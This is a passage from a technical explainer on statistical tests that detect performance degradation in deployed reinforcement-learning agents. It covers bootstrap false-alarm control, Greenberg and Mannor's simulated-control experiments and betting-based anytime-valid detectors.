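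The idea of looking back over a limited number of observations is much older than its use for trained agents. In *Control Charts Based on Weighted Sums*, Lai studied factory inspection schemes that stop production when a weighted sum of the last $k$ samples reaches a threshold. The most recent sample gets at least as much weight as any earlier one. Giving recent episodes more weight would reduce the influence of old good episodes after a sudden fall in performance, but it would also make the average noisier and so less sensitive to slight falls.

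In Greenberg and Mannor's pseudocode, checks begin only after enough episodes to fill the longest horizon, which would leave a new agent unmonitored for its first 50 episodes. In their experiments, they put a random sample of episodes from the unchanged environment before each run so that the monitor could start at once. An operator can do the same with the last episodes of the trial period, as long as those episodes were normal.

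## Setting the alarm threshold by resampling whole episodes

Each check of a running agent produces a p-value, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold $\kappa$. For HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor need a $\kappa$ low enough that at most 5% of 50-episode runs in an unchanged environment contain a false alarm among their 4,000 checks. They find this threshold with BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control), which simulates such runs from reference episodes.

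### Why the older corrections do not fit

For the HalfCheetah monitor, the Bonferroni correction would set $\kappa = 0.0000125$. A bootstrap p-value can fall below this only with at least 80,000 artificial samples. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent checks, gives nearly the same value, 0.0000128. Neither correction accounts for the overlap between checks.

Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, tried both corrections on simulated daily data with overlapping checks. The corrections often kept false alarms below the permitted rate but missed many changes that were detected using a threshold set by simulation. Testing every day at the 5% level without correction produced far too many false alarms over 14 days.

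Statisticians use alpha-spending rules when they test clinical trial data repeatedly. Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same significance level at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts very strict and becomes more lenient. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall two-sided level of 5%, Pocock's rule uses a level of about 1.6% each time, while O'Brien and Fleming's uses about 0.0005% at the first look and 4.1% at the last.

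These rules allow for overlap between looks, but they assume that the data are normal and that each look adds new, independent patients to all the earlier ones. A monitor with a fixed lookback horizon breaks the second assumption because it drops old episodes. A check in mid-episode breaks it too, because the new time-steps are correlated with those already counted. The rules also need a planned number of looks, which Martin and colleagues consider a poor fit for open-ended monitoring. Greenberg and Mannor use a constant threshold similar to Pocock's, but they find it by simulation.

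### The procedure step by step

BFAR takes the reference dataset, the statistics and horizons that the monitor will use, the length of a run $\tilde h$, and the permitted false alarm probability $\alpha_0$. It then works as follows:

1. Draw whole reference episodes at random with replacement and join them into one sequence. For HalfCheetah this takes 100 episodes, of which 50 provide a history for the longest horizon and 50 form the run itself.
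2. Go through the run as the monitor would, and compute a p-value at every test-point for each statistic and horizon.
3. Keep the smallest of these p-values.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, and use the $\alpha_0$-quantile of the smallest p-values as the threshold.

A run contains a false alarm exactly when its smallest p-value is below the threshold, so only that p-value needs to be kept from each run. There is no need to work out how the 4,000 checks depend on one another, because they overlap in the simulation just as they do in the real monitor. Since each simulated run starts with a full history, the limit applies to any 50 consecutive episodes in an unchanged environment, including those late in the agent's deployment.

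Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed resampling the most extreme of many test results in 1993. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) explains that their method is less conservative than Bonferroni's because it accounts for dependence between tests. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, the method's threshold approaches the best possible one as the number of tests grows. Greenberg and Mannor adapt the idea to correlated rewards by resampling whole episodes.

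They support BFAR with experiments but do not prove that it meets its false alarm limit. For a different monitoring method, *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series* (2020) proves that a bootstrap threshold gives the intended false alarm probability as the amount of data grows.

### An example with ten simulated runs

Suppose a small monitor makes 200 checks per run, and its operator accepts a false alarm in 20% of runs. Ten simulated runs have these smallest p-values, in ascending order:

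0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008, 0.011, 0.015, 0.019, 0.030, 0.041, 0.052

A threshold of 0.006 would have caused false alarms in two of the ten runs, which is the permitted 20%. A threshold of 0.05 would have caused them in nine runs, and Bonferroni's threshold, $0.20/200 = 0.001$, in none. Because the 200 checks overlap, at a threshold of 0.006 they produce a false alarm about as often as 37 independent checks would.

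Ten runs are far too few in practice. With 1,000 runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is roughly the 50th smallest value, and the actual false alarm rate will usually lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. This range accounts only for the randomness of the simulation, and a small reference dataset adds further error.

With a constant threshold, a false alarm is more likely at the first check than at later ones. In the example, the first check has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, but the 200 checks together have only a 20% chance, or about 0.1% each. Later checks are less likely to raise the first alarm because most of their data were also in the previous check, which raised none. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) and *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) vary the threshold to keep this probability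 the same at every step. The difference matters little for a monitor that runs for months. But an operator who restarts a BFAR monitor every few episodes, with a fresh random history each time, will get more false alarms than the limit suggests.

### Checks in the middle of an episode

A HalfCheetah check at time-step 250 with a horizon of 5 episodes needs artificial samples, each containing five complete episodes and the first quarter of a sixth. BFAR can reuse one set of samples for every check at that step with that horizon, so with 40 test-points per episode and two horizons, it needs only 80 sets for all its simulated runs. P-values also let checks of different lengths share a threshold, which would make no sense for raw sums of 5 and 50 episodes.

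The complete episodes in each check can hide a sudden failure. Suppose an episode has 40 independent blocks, each with a standard deviation of 1, and $\kappa$ corresponds to 3.5 standard deviations below normal. Ten blocks into a bad episode, a check with a horizon of 5 combines ten bad blocks with 200 good ones. It has an even chance of raising an alarm only if the bad blocks average about 5 standard deviations below normal. For a check on the current episode alone, an average of about 1.1 standard deviations below normal is enough. An operator who wants alarms within an episode could therefore add a horizon of zero complete episodes.

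That short horizon needs a large reference dataset, though. Suppose a monitor tests every return on its own for 50 episodes, and the dataset has 300 episodes. About 15% of simulated runs will include the worst reference episode. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, BFAR will set the threshold so that only a return lower than all 300 triggers an alarm. No simulated run can contain such a return, so the simulation will show no false alarms. In reality, the lowest of 350 returns from an unchanged agent has a $50/350$, or 14%, chance of being among the 50 new ones. Reducing this to 5% would take 950 reference episodes. The problem is smaller for longer horizons, because a few hundred episodes can form an enormous number of combinations.

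### Several statistics at once

BFAR can also set the threshold for several statistics that run in parallel, as in Greenberg and Mannor's Mixed Degradation Test (MDT). MDT computes the plain mean, Hotelling's statistic and PDT at each test-point and raises an alarm if any of the three has a low enough p-value.

The loss of sensitivity depends on how correlated the statistics are. If they nearly always agree, using several of them hardly changes the smallest p-value of a run. If the small monitor in the example used three unrelated statistics, it would have as many chances of a false alarm as 111 independent checks, and its threshold would drop from 0.006 to about 0.002. For a normally distributed statistic, the alarm level would move from 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations below its usual mean. That loss of sensitivity seems acceptable when nobody knows which time-steps a fall in performance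 will affect.

### Resolution and computing time

Too few artificial samples can produce a monitor that never raises an alarm. With $B = 999$, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. If more than 5% of simulated runs contain a p-value of exactly 0.001, the 5% quantile is also 0.001. The monitor raises an alarm only when a p-value falls below this quantile, so it cannot raise one however badly the agent performs. Greenberg and Mannor's pseudocode checks for this case and stops with an error.

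The operator can then increase $B$, permit more false alarms, or apply the limit to a shorter run. It is best to choose $B$ well above the minimum needed. If the right threshold is 0.0005, 9,999 artificial samples are enough to produce p-values below it, but a p-value near the threshold depends on only about five of them and will be imprecise.

BFAR took about 30 minutes per environment and statistic on one processor core, or several hours for all of Greenberg and Mannor's experiments. It only has to run once, before deployment, and can run in parallel on several cores. An operator who saves the smallest p-values can later change $\alpha_0$ without repeating the simulation, but must repeat it after changing the statistic, horizon or reference dataset.

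### When one episode resembles the next

BFAR assumes that episodes are independent and identically distributed. A simulator that starts each episode from a fresh random state meets this condition, but a real system may not. For example, a car may make a dozen drives in the same rain, or a robot's motors may stay warm from one task to the next.

Suppose successive returns have a correlation of 0.3, returns two episodes apart have a correlation of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and so on. The variance of an average over many episodes is then

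$$\frac{1+0.3}{1-0.3} \approx 1.86$$

times what it would be for independent episodes, and the standard deviation is 1.36 times as large. Resampling puts the episodes in random order, so the artificial averages vary too little. An individual test with a nominal level of 5% will actually have a false alarm rate of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-1.645}{1.36}\right) \approx 11\%.$$

The error is larger at the stricter thresholds a sequential test uses. With a threshold 3 standard deviations below normal, the chance of a false alarm in a single check is about ten times what it should be. If a monitor checks the average of the last 50 returns after every episode, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of 50-episode runs, a rough calculation puts the actual rate at about 20%. Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, warn of the same effect in methods that search long recordings for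 changes.

Developers can check for this problem by computing the correlation between successive returns in the reference dataset, provided they recorded the episodes one after another and stored them in that order. With 300 episodes, the standard error is about 0.06, so a correlation of 0.3 will be easy to detect. A correlation of 0.1 may go undetected, but it raises the false alarm rate of the individual test only to about 7%.

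If there is a correlation, they can draw blocks of consecutive episodes. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) describes the original version of this method, which Hans Künsch published in 1989. It cuts a series into overlapping blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them. This preserves the correlation within each block but makes values on either side of a join independent. Here each value would be a whole episode. With blocks of seven episodes, the false alarm rate in the example would fall from 11% to about 6%.

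Only the first step of BFAR has to change. Correlation still makes the individual p-values too small, but it now does so in the simulated runs too, so the threshold drops to compensate.

Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation, but there are fewer of them. A dataset of 300 episodes contains only 42 separate blocks of seven, so the threshold is less certain than with 300 independent episodes. According to *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023), the blocks must get longer as the dataset grows for tests to have the right false alarm rate. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* gives a length proportional to the cube root of the number of observations. The cube root of 300 is 6.7, but the multiplier is not specified, and the best length also depends on how long the correlations last. Prabashwara and colleagues use a tapered version, which gives less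 weight to values near the ends of a block so that the joins between blocks matter less.

Resampling blocks of episodes corrects the false alarm rate but cannot make the average less noisy. With a correlation of 0.3 between successive episodes, detecting a given drop in performance with the same power takes about 1.86 times as many episodes as with independent episodes.

### Reference data from one season or one machine

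Reference episodes can be independent of one another and still represent normal performance poorly, for example if they were all recorded in summer. Simply adding winter episodes can make the problem worse.

Suppose a healthy agent's returns average 100 in summer and 94 in winter, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Developers pool equal numbers of episodes from the two seasons. A 5% test on 50 new episodes then raises an alarm when their average return is below about 94.6. In winter, this test gives a false alarm about two times in three. In summer, it detects a 5-point fall only 38% of the time, compared with 97% for a test that uses summer episodes alone.

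Recording a separate reference dataset for each season solves both problems, but it takes most of a year, each season needs enough episodes of its own, and someone must decide which dataset applies in an unusually cold October.

Differences between machines cause similar errors. Suppose the average returns of healthy robots in a fleet have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each robot's episode returns have a standard deviation of 10 points around its own average. The table shows what happens when operators test 50 episodes from a healthy robot at a nominal 5% level, assuming large reference datasets.

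| Reference data | Alarm level | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One other robot | 2.3 points below that robot's average | 30% |
| Many robots, with episodes drawn from all of them at random | 2.4 points below the fleet average | 23% |
| Many robots, with each artificial sample drawn from a single robot | 5.5 points below the fleet average | 5% |
| The same robot | 2.3 points below its own average | 5% |

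Mixing episodes from many robots in each resample helps little, because the differences between robots almost cancel out. Drawing each resample from a single robot preserves these differences and gives the right false alarm rate. However, the alarm threshold is then so low that the test misses many real drops in performance of 3 or 4 points. Operators also need recordings from dozens of robots to know how much the robots differ.

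A reference dataset for each robot gives the most sensitive test, but operators must record it before they can start monitoring. In a study of unstable mood, Martin and colleagues similarly use 14 days of smartphone data as a baseline for each of 41 adolescents and young adults, and they record a new baseline after every alarm. They set a common threshold by simulating data with the average correlations of all participants, because their simulations suggested that the threshold depends little on these correlations.

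### Checking and replacing the reference data

The environment may also have changed while developers were recording the data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that can detect both abrupt and gradual changes in recorded data. It estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the future reward expected from taking that action and then following the best policy. It makes separate estimates from the data before and after each possible change point, and rejects stationarity if they differ too much. To find how large a difference chance alone can produce, it repeatedly multiplies the errors in the data by random numbers, a method called the multiplier bootstrap.

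The test was applied to a study that sent activity prompts to the phones of medical interns, who may stop responding over time. For interns in some specialties, learning a policy only from the data collected since the last change added an estimated 100 steps per person per day.

Developers of a fixed agent could use the same approach to find the most recent stable part of their recordings. However, the test needs states and actions as well as rewards, and it concerns the best policy, which may not be the one they deployed. Prabashwara and colleagues' method needs only one series, such as the agent's returns. It compares neighbouring stretches of the series and can detect changes in the spread as well as the mean, but they designed it for series much longer than a few hundred returns.

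Neither method can establish whether the recording period resembles the months to come. A dataset from one steady summer would pass both checks. If conditions change permanently but performance remains acceptable, such as after a city lowers its speed limits, the operator has to record new reference data. Recording 300 episodes takes 50 days for a car that makes six drives a day, and during that time the operator must either do without the monitor or accept false alarms from the old dataset. Someone also has to confirm by other means that the car is driving well, because any undetected fault will be recorded as normal behavior.

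## What the experiments on simulated control tasks found

So far, the evidence for UDT, PDT and BFAR has been mostly theorems and invented examples. To test these methods on trained agents, Greenberg and Mannor froze three agents, changed their simulated environments, and recorded how often and how soon six tests raised an alarm.

### Three agents in altered environments

The researchers trained one agent for each of three tasks with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm that improves both a policy and an estimate of the rewards the policy will earn. In Pendulum, the agent has to keep a pole pointing upwards. HalfCheetah is the running task from the first section, and in Humanoid a simulated person has to walk without falling. The researchers recorded a reference dataset for each agent, then ran the agent in altered versions of its environment without letting it adapt.

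| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations | Force penalty, noise in the actions, pole length, pole mass | Force penalty, mass, gravity | Force penalty, leg size |
| Time-steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Time-steps averaged into one block | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Checks per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Runs per scenario | 100 | 100 | 100 |
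| Episodes per run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback horizons, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Permitted false alarms | 5% of runs | 5% of runs | 5% of runs |

A scenario is one alteration of a particular size, such as a force penalty set to 130% of its normal value. The penalty grows with the square of the force and, in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, is usually a small part of the reward. Some altered tasks may be no harder than the originals. A lighter pole, for example, may be just as easy to balance, but Greenberg and Mannor expected rewards to fall because the agent had learned to balance a different pole.

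In each run, the environment changed abruptly between two episodes and then stayed constant. The experiments therefore don't show how long detection takes for gradual changes, such as brake wear, or for faults that begin mid-episode.

### The six tests

Three of the tests were existing methods: the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test. The other three were UDT, PDT with $p = 0.9$, and MDT, which runs PDT alongside standard tests. BFAR set the threshold for all six tests, so they had the same false alarm limit.

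CUSUM has no lookback horizon, so Greenberg and Mannor started it a full horizon before each run. They divided each reward by the usual standard deviation at its time-step and counted it as evidence of a fall only if it was more than half a standard deviation below normal. The CUSUM example in the section on sequential tests applied the same cut-off to the returns of whole episodes. Two other ways of scaling the rewards gave no better results. How quickly CUSUM detects a fall depends on the cut-off, but the comparison covers only this one.

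In the main text of their paper, MDT runs the plain mean, Hotelling's test and PDT in parallel, but in the appendix on implementation, it combines only the plain mean and PDT, and its statistic is the smaller of their two p-values. In his blog post, Greenberg calls MDT a mix of PDT and "standard tests", and the plural fits the main text better.

The version of MDT in the main text includes Hotelling's test, so it can raise an alarm when every reward has gone up, while the version in the appendix tests only for decreases. Anyone reproducing the results should check which version the published code runs.

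### False alarms near the limit

In the unchanged environments, all six tests raised false alarms in close to 5% of runs. BFAR had used only the reference datasets, not episodes from these runs. The rewards in all three tasks were clearly correlated and far from normally distributed, so this is good evidence that resampling whole episodes works despite both problems.

A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, 100 runs can easily produce anywhere from 1 to 9 false alarms. The results agree across three tasks and six tests, which makes a large error unlikely, but the six tests all monitored the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

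The simulator also made detection easier for BFAR than it would be in practice, because the episodes were independent and the reference datasets were large. A car that makes six drives a day would need more than four years to record 10,000 drives.

### What the weighted tests detected

In every run, UDT, PDT and MDT detected the raised force penalty in all three tasks and the noise in Pendulum's actions, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test very rarely detected these changes. When a test detects a change in 100 out of 100 runs, its true detection rate is at least 97%, with 95% confidence.

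Some detections took longer. In the slides for their conference talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) report that MDT had a 40% chance of detecting one of the degradations within $10^4$ time-steps. Runs in Pendulum and Humanoid lasted only 6,000 steps, so this figure must come from HalfCheetah, where $10^4$ steps are ten episodes. The degradation was probably the 10% increase in the force penalty, since detecting that increase required the long lookback horizon.

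In Pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect even a tripled force penalty, because the reward's variance differs enormously from one time-step to another. The noisy steps are probably the early ones, when the agent swings the pole up from a random starting position. Once the pole is upright, the reward hardly varies.

As an invented example, suppose an episode has ten noisy blocks, each with a variance of 100,000, and ten quiet blocks, each with a variance of 1, all independent and normally distributed. Every block then loses 1 point. With ten episodes of data, a 5% test on the plain mean detects the fall 6% of the time, while UDT detects it almost always. With a single episode, UDT would still detect it 94% of the time. By the formula for $G^2$, the plain mean needs about 25,000 times as many episodes as UDT for the same power.

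But in this example, the agent loses only 20 points per episode, while the standard deviation of its return is 1,000. The real losses in Pendulum may also have been small relative to the standard deviation. With a horizon of 30 episodes and a threshold of about 3 standard deviations, a test on the plain mean should often detect falls larger than $3/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.55$ standard deviations of the return. The test missed the tripled penalty, so the agent probably lost less than that. An operator who pays for the electricity would want to know about such a loss, but one who only needs the pole to stay up might not want the alarm.

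CUSUM probably did poorly for a different reason. In the invented episode, a loss of 1 point is a full standard deviation at the quiet blocks, so CUSUM's sum rises there by about 0.5 per block, or 5 in total. At the noisy blocks the loss is negligible relative to the noise, and the sum falls by about 0.5 per block, so it grows little from one episode to the next. A CUSUM that added up one UDT score per episode would avoid this, but it would have to wait for each episode to end. The experiments did not include such a test, so they don't show how much of UDT's advantage comes from its weights and how much comes from using a lookback horizon instead of a cumulative sum.

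In their abstract, Greenberg and Mannor describe their test as more powerful than standard tests, "often by orders of magnitude". The paper's introduction and Greenberg's blog post limit this claim to certain cases. Runs of 30 or 50 episodes are also too short to measure very large differences. If one test raises an alarm after three episodes and another has raised none after 30, the second takes at least ten times as long in that run, but the run is too short to show how much longer.

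The size of the advantage also depends on the agent. A pendulum agent that never learned to balance the pole would have noisy rewards throughout the episode, and UDT would gain less from its weights. The experiments used only one agent per task, all trained with the same algorithm, so the 100 runs per scenario do not measure how much the results vary between agents. There seems to be no independent replication or later head-to-head comparison, although the published code should make one fairly easy.

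### When 100 steps are better than ten episodes

Greenberg and Mannor also ran individual tests on the first part of each run, using samples of different lengths. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test detected the change more often from the first 100 time-steps than from one or even ten whole episodes. Greenberg says that these tests' detection rates fell during the first episode and did not fully recover after many more.

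This happens because rewards are much noisier late in a HalfCheetah episode than at the start. Suppose an episode has 40 independent blocks, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the first four blocks and 12 in each of the other 36. The changed environment lowers the mean reward of every block by 1 point. The table gives the power of tests at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed rewards.

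| Data | Plain mean | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 time-steps (four blocks) | 64% | 64% |
| One episode | 14% | 66% |
| Ten episodes | 54% | almost 100% |

In the plain mean, the 36 noisy blocks obscure the four quiet ones. UDT gives each noisy block 1/144 of the weight of a quiet one, so the rest of the first episode helps it only a little but does no harm. Each further episode adds four more quiet blocks.

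Hotelling's test accounts for the variances, but it loses power as the number of blocks grows. In this example, its power drops from about 31% on the first 100 steps to 12% on a whole episode. Its power rises to 97% with ten episodes, so the example does not reproduce the worst of the HalfCheetah results. CUSUM divides by the standard deviation rather than the variance, so it still gives the noisy blocks too much weight.

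An operator could avoid the problem by applying the plain mean to the first 100 steps of every episode. That would work for a drop in performance that affects the whole episode, but it would miss a fault that appears only later, such as a motor that overheats after several minutes.

### The longer pole

The weights that worked well for the force penalty caused detection failures when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole, because the rewards with the largest weights rose slightly.

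If each of the ten noisy blocks in the invented Pendulum episode loses 100 points and each of the ten quiet blocks gains 0.1 points, the agent loses 999 points per episode. That is almost one standard deviation of its return and 50 times the loss in the earlier example. Yet UDT's weighted sum rises, because each quiet block has 100,000 times the weight of a noisy one. The table compares this change with the earlier one for 5% tests on ten episodes. In the last column, both tests run in parallel at 2.5% each.

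| Change | Plain mean | UDT | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every block loses 1 point | 6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Noisy blocks lose 100 points, quiet blocks gain 0.1 | 94% | 0.4% | 88% |

PDT helps little here because, with $p = 0.9$, it drops only two of the 20 blocks, which leaves at least eight quiet blocks that have gained. It did better in HalfCheetah with increased gravity, where the weights are less extreme and dropping a few blocks can remove most of the misleading ones.

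The last column of the table shows why Greenberg and Mannor recommend MDT. Splitting the permitted false alarms between two tests slightly reduces power, but each test detects changes that the other misses. MDT was the only one of their tests to work reasonably well in every scenario, including the altered pole lengths and masses, and it never did much worse than the better of its two components. However, they evaluated it on the same scenarios that revealed the weaknesses of UDT and PDT, so its robustness to other kinds of change is less certain.

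Running several tests also takes little computing time. On one processor core, all six together took ten minutes per scenario for thousands of episodes, or a fraction of a second per episode.

### Is an alarm about the shorter pole a false one?

Shortening the pole increased the average reward, but the covariance-based tests still raised an alarm. Under the definition BFAR uses, this was not a false alarm, because the environment had changed, but it did not correctly detect a degradation either, because some rewards had gone up. The test could only decide between the null hypothesis and the alternative, and both were false in this case.

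Greenberg and Mannor see such alarms as an early warning. This is plausible for a part that wears out, if the first signs appear in the quiet steps. But the experiments do not test it, because every alteration stayed the same size throughout a run. To support the claim, an experiment would have to shorten the pole gradually and show that the alarms come before the return falls.

An operator who responds to the alarm by halting the agent stops it when its returns are higher than before. To avoid this, the operator can first compare the average return since the alarm with the reference average, although this may take many episodes if returns are noisy. Greenberg and Mannor suggest that future research could replace the alternative hypothesis with one that allows a mix of losses and gains.

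## Tests whose false alarm bound holds at any time

BFAR limits the probability of a false alarm in a run of fixed length. An anytime-valid test can limit it for as long as the monitor runs, however often the operator checks the results. Many such tests work like a series of bets.

### Betting that the agent will fail

Suppose an agent normally fails in 5% of its episodes, and its operator wants to detect a rise to 20%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before every episode that the agent will fail. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by $0.20/0.05 = 4$, and each success multiplies it by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$. While the agent performs normally, the average multiplier is

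$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1,$$

so the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. If the failure rate rises to 20%, it typically grows by about 15% per episode. Great wealth is therefore evidence of degradation. (The wealth is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, without the lower boundary.)

In 1939 Jean Ville proved how unlikely great wealth is if nothing has changed. If $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ episodes, Ville's inequality states that

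$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when the wealth reaches 20, and let $p$ be the probability that it ever does. The average final wealth is then at least $20p$. No stopping rule can raise the average above 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Three failures at the start are enough, since they bring the wealth to 64. The true probability of a false alarm in this example is about 3%, less than the 5% bound, because the wealth usually jumps well past 20.

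The argument doesn't require independent episodes. The chance of failure may vary and may depend on earlier episodes, as long as it never exceeds 5%. A car that fails on 2% of dry drives and 4% of wet ones meets this condition even if the rain lasts for weeks. But if the car fails on 12% of wet drives and its yearly average is 5%, a wet month may well trigger an alarm, and the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

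### A good record delays the alarm

After 20 successes in a row, the gambler's wealth is 0.03, and reaching 20 takes five failures instead of three. As with Wald's ratio, the delay grows the longer the agent has performed normally. If the failure rate rises to 20% after 1,000 normal episodes, the alarm comes about 700 episodes after the rise, compared with about 25 if the rate rises at the start.

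Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this delay by starting a new wealth process at every observation. In the example, a new gambler would arrive before each episode with a wealth of 1. Adding up the wealth of all the gamblers gives an e-detector, which the monitor can update with

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

where $L_n$ is the latest multiplier, 4 or 0.84. The gamblers who arrived during the good years have almost nothing left, but those who arrive around the time of the change start with a full stake.

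The guarantee is weaker because it bounds the average time until a false alarm (the average run length), not the probability of ever raising one. By episode $n$ the gamblers have brought in a total of $n$, and while the agent's performance has not dropped, they hold no more than that on average. If the alarm goes off when they hold 1,000, the average time until a false alarm must therefore be at least 1,000 episodes.

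Using only the richest gambler's wealth, instead of the sum over all gamblers, gives a version of CUSUM with the same bound. This version can be very conservative, which makes it less sensitive. With a threshold of 1,000 in the example, its average run length would be well over 10,000 episodes by a rough calculation. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless there are enough data from before the change to calculate a lower threshold for the maximum.

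They also describe a compromise that keeps the lifetime guarantee by requiring the gamblers' starting stakes to add up to no more than 1, so later gamblers start with less. For example, the gambler who arrives before episode $j$ could start with $1/(j(j+1))$. The detection delay still grows with the time of the change, but only logarithmically.

The table gives rough average detection delays for a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 20%. The last row is a simple fixed-horizon monitor, the kind of monitor for which BFAR would set the threshold. Its false alarm rate is below 5% per 50 episodes. It takes slightly longer to detect a change at the start because its window does not yet contain earlier failures.

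| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Change at the start | After 1,000 episodes | After 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, alarm at 20 | 5% over the whole lifetime | 25 | 700 | 6,700 |
| New gamblers with shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | 5% over the whole lifetime | 25 | 100 | 140 |
| New gamblers with full stakes, alarm at 1,000 | Average run length of at least 1,000 | 35 | 30–35 | 30–35 |
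| Eight failures in the last 50 episodes | 5% per 50 episodes | 40 | 35 | 35 |

For an agent that will run for years, the lifetime guarantee with shrinking stakes adds about 100 episodes to the detection delay here. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day, but not for a car that makes six trips a day.

### Choosing the bet

As with CUSUM, the gambler has to guess the size of the change. If the failure rate rises only to 10%, a bet designed for 20% typically loses 1.6% of the wealth per episode, and the alarm may never sound. A bet designed for 10% multiplies the wealth by 2 after a failure and by 0.95 after a success, and would detect this rise in about 160 episodes.

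The gambler can also split the money equally between several bets, say three. The total is then always at least a third of what the gambler would have had by putting it all on the best bet. In the example, splitting adds at most about eight episodes to the delay in detecting a rise to 20%. It also works for the restarting version, because an average of e-detectors is an e-detector.

Nothing here requires a simple success or failure. For any loss $z_t$ between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, the wealth can be

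$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - \epsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable expected loss and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 3.16$, this gives the multipliers 4 and 0.84 again. The bet may depend on everything seen so far but not on the loss it is about to meet, and it must lie between 0 and $1/\epsilon$ so that the wealth never becomes negative. Snyder and colleagues' comparison of mean scores, from the section on individual tests, makes the same assumption.

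Shin and colleagues applied such a test to a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, using the point difference in each game. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and looked for a rise in the team's average point difference from $-1$ or less to more than $+1$. The e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Its threshold was derived mathematically. Setting a threshold by simulation from old games would have been questionable, because the team's performance had varied so much.

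### Tracking the average risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a lifetime test for prediction models. It compares two quantities. The source risk $R_0$ is the expected loss under the original conditions, and the running test risk is the average expected loss since deployment,

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i,$$

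where $r_i$ is the expected loss on case $i$. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, both are failure rates. The monitor should raise an alarm only if $\bar R_t$ exceeds $R_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, the tolerance rule from the section on what counts as degradation.

Neither risk is known exactly. The monitor therefore computes an upper confidence limit $U$ for the source risk from a reference sample, and updates a lower limit $L_t$ for the running test risk as new losses arrive. It raises the alarm when

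$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The lower limits form a confidence sequence, meaning that they are all correct at once with a chosen probability. One can build such a sequence by having a separate gambler bet against each possible value of the risk. $L_t$ is then the lowest value whose gambler has not yet won enough money to reject it.

The operator divides the permitted false alarm probability between the two limits, usually in half. This procedure allows for error in the reference average, which the bootstrap tests in earlier sections treat as exact. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference cases, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the error rate observed on those cases. With a tolerance of 5 points, $L_t$ had to exceed that observed rate by about 7.5 points to trigger the alarm.

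They also simulated repeatedly applying a standard test with a 10% error rate, instead of a confidence sequence, to a growing sample of up to 1,000 observations whose distribution never changed. The share of runs with a false alarm soon rose above 10%, while the betting-based limits kept it below 10%. A Bonferroni-type correction made the standard limits wider than the betting-based ones at every sample size they tried.

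Their method distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones in image recognition. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they set a tolerance of 10 percentage points and ran 50 trials for each type of distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it would hardly trouble a human reader. In another experiment with three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently pushed the error past a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

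### The cost of a running average

An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises from 5% to 20% after 1,000 episodes, and the tolerance is 5 points. After $n$ more episodes, the running test risk is

$$\frac{50 + 0.2\,n}{1000 + n},$$

which passes 10% only when $n$ exceeds 500. If the change comes after 10,000 episodes, it takes 5,000. The alarm comes later still, because the lower confidence limit also has to pass 10%, and the uncertainty in the source risk pushes the threshold higher.

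A temporary degradation may never be detected. If the failure rate returns to 5% after 400 bad episodes, the running test risk never exceeds 9.3%. By the test's definition there was nothing to detect, even though the agent failed in 80 of those 400 episodes, which would matter to passengers if it were driving a car.

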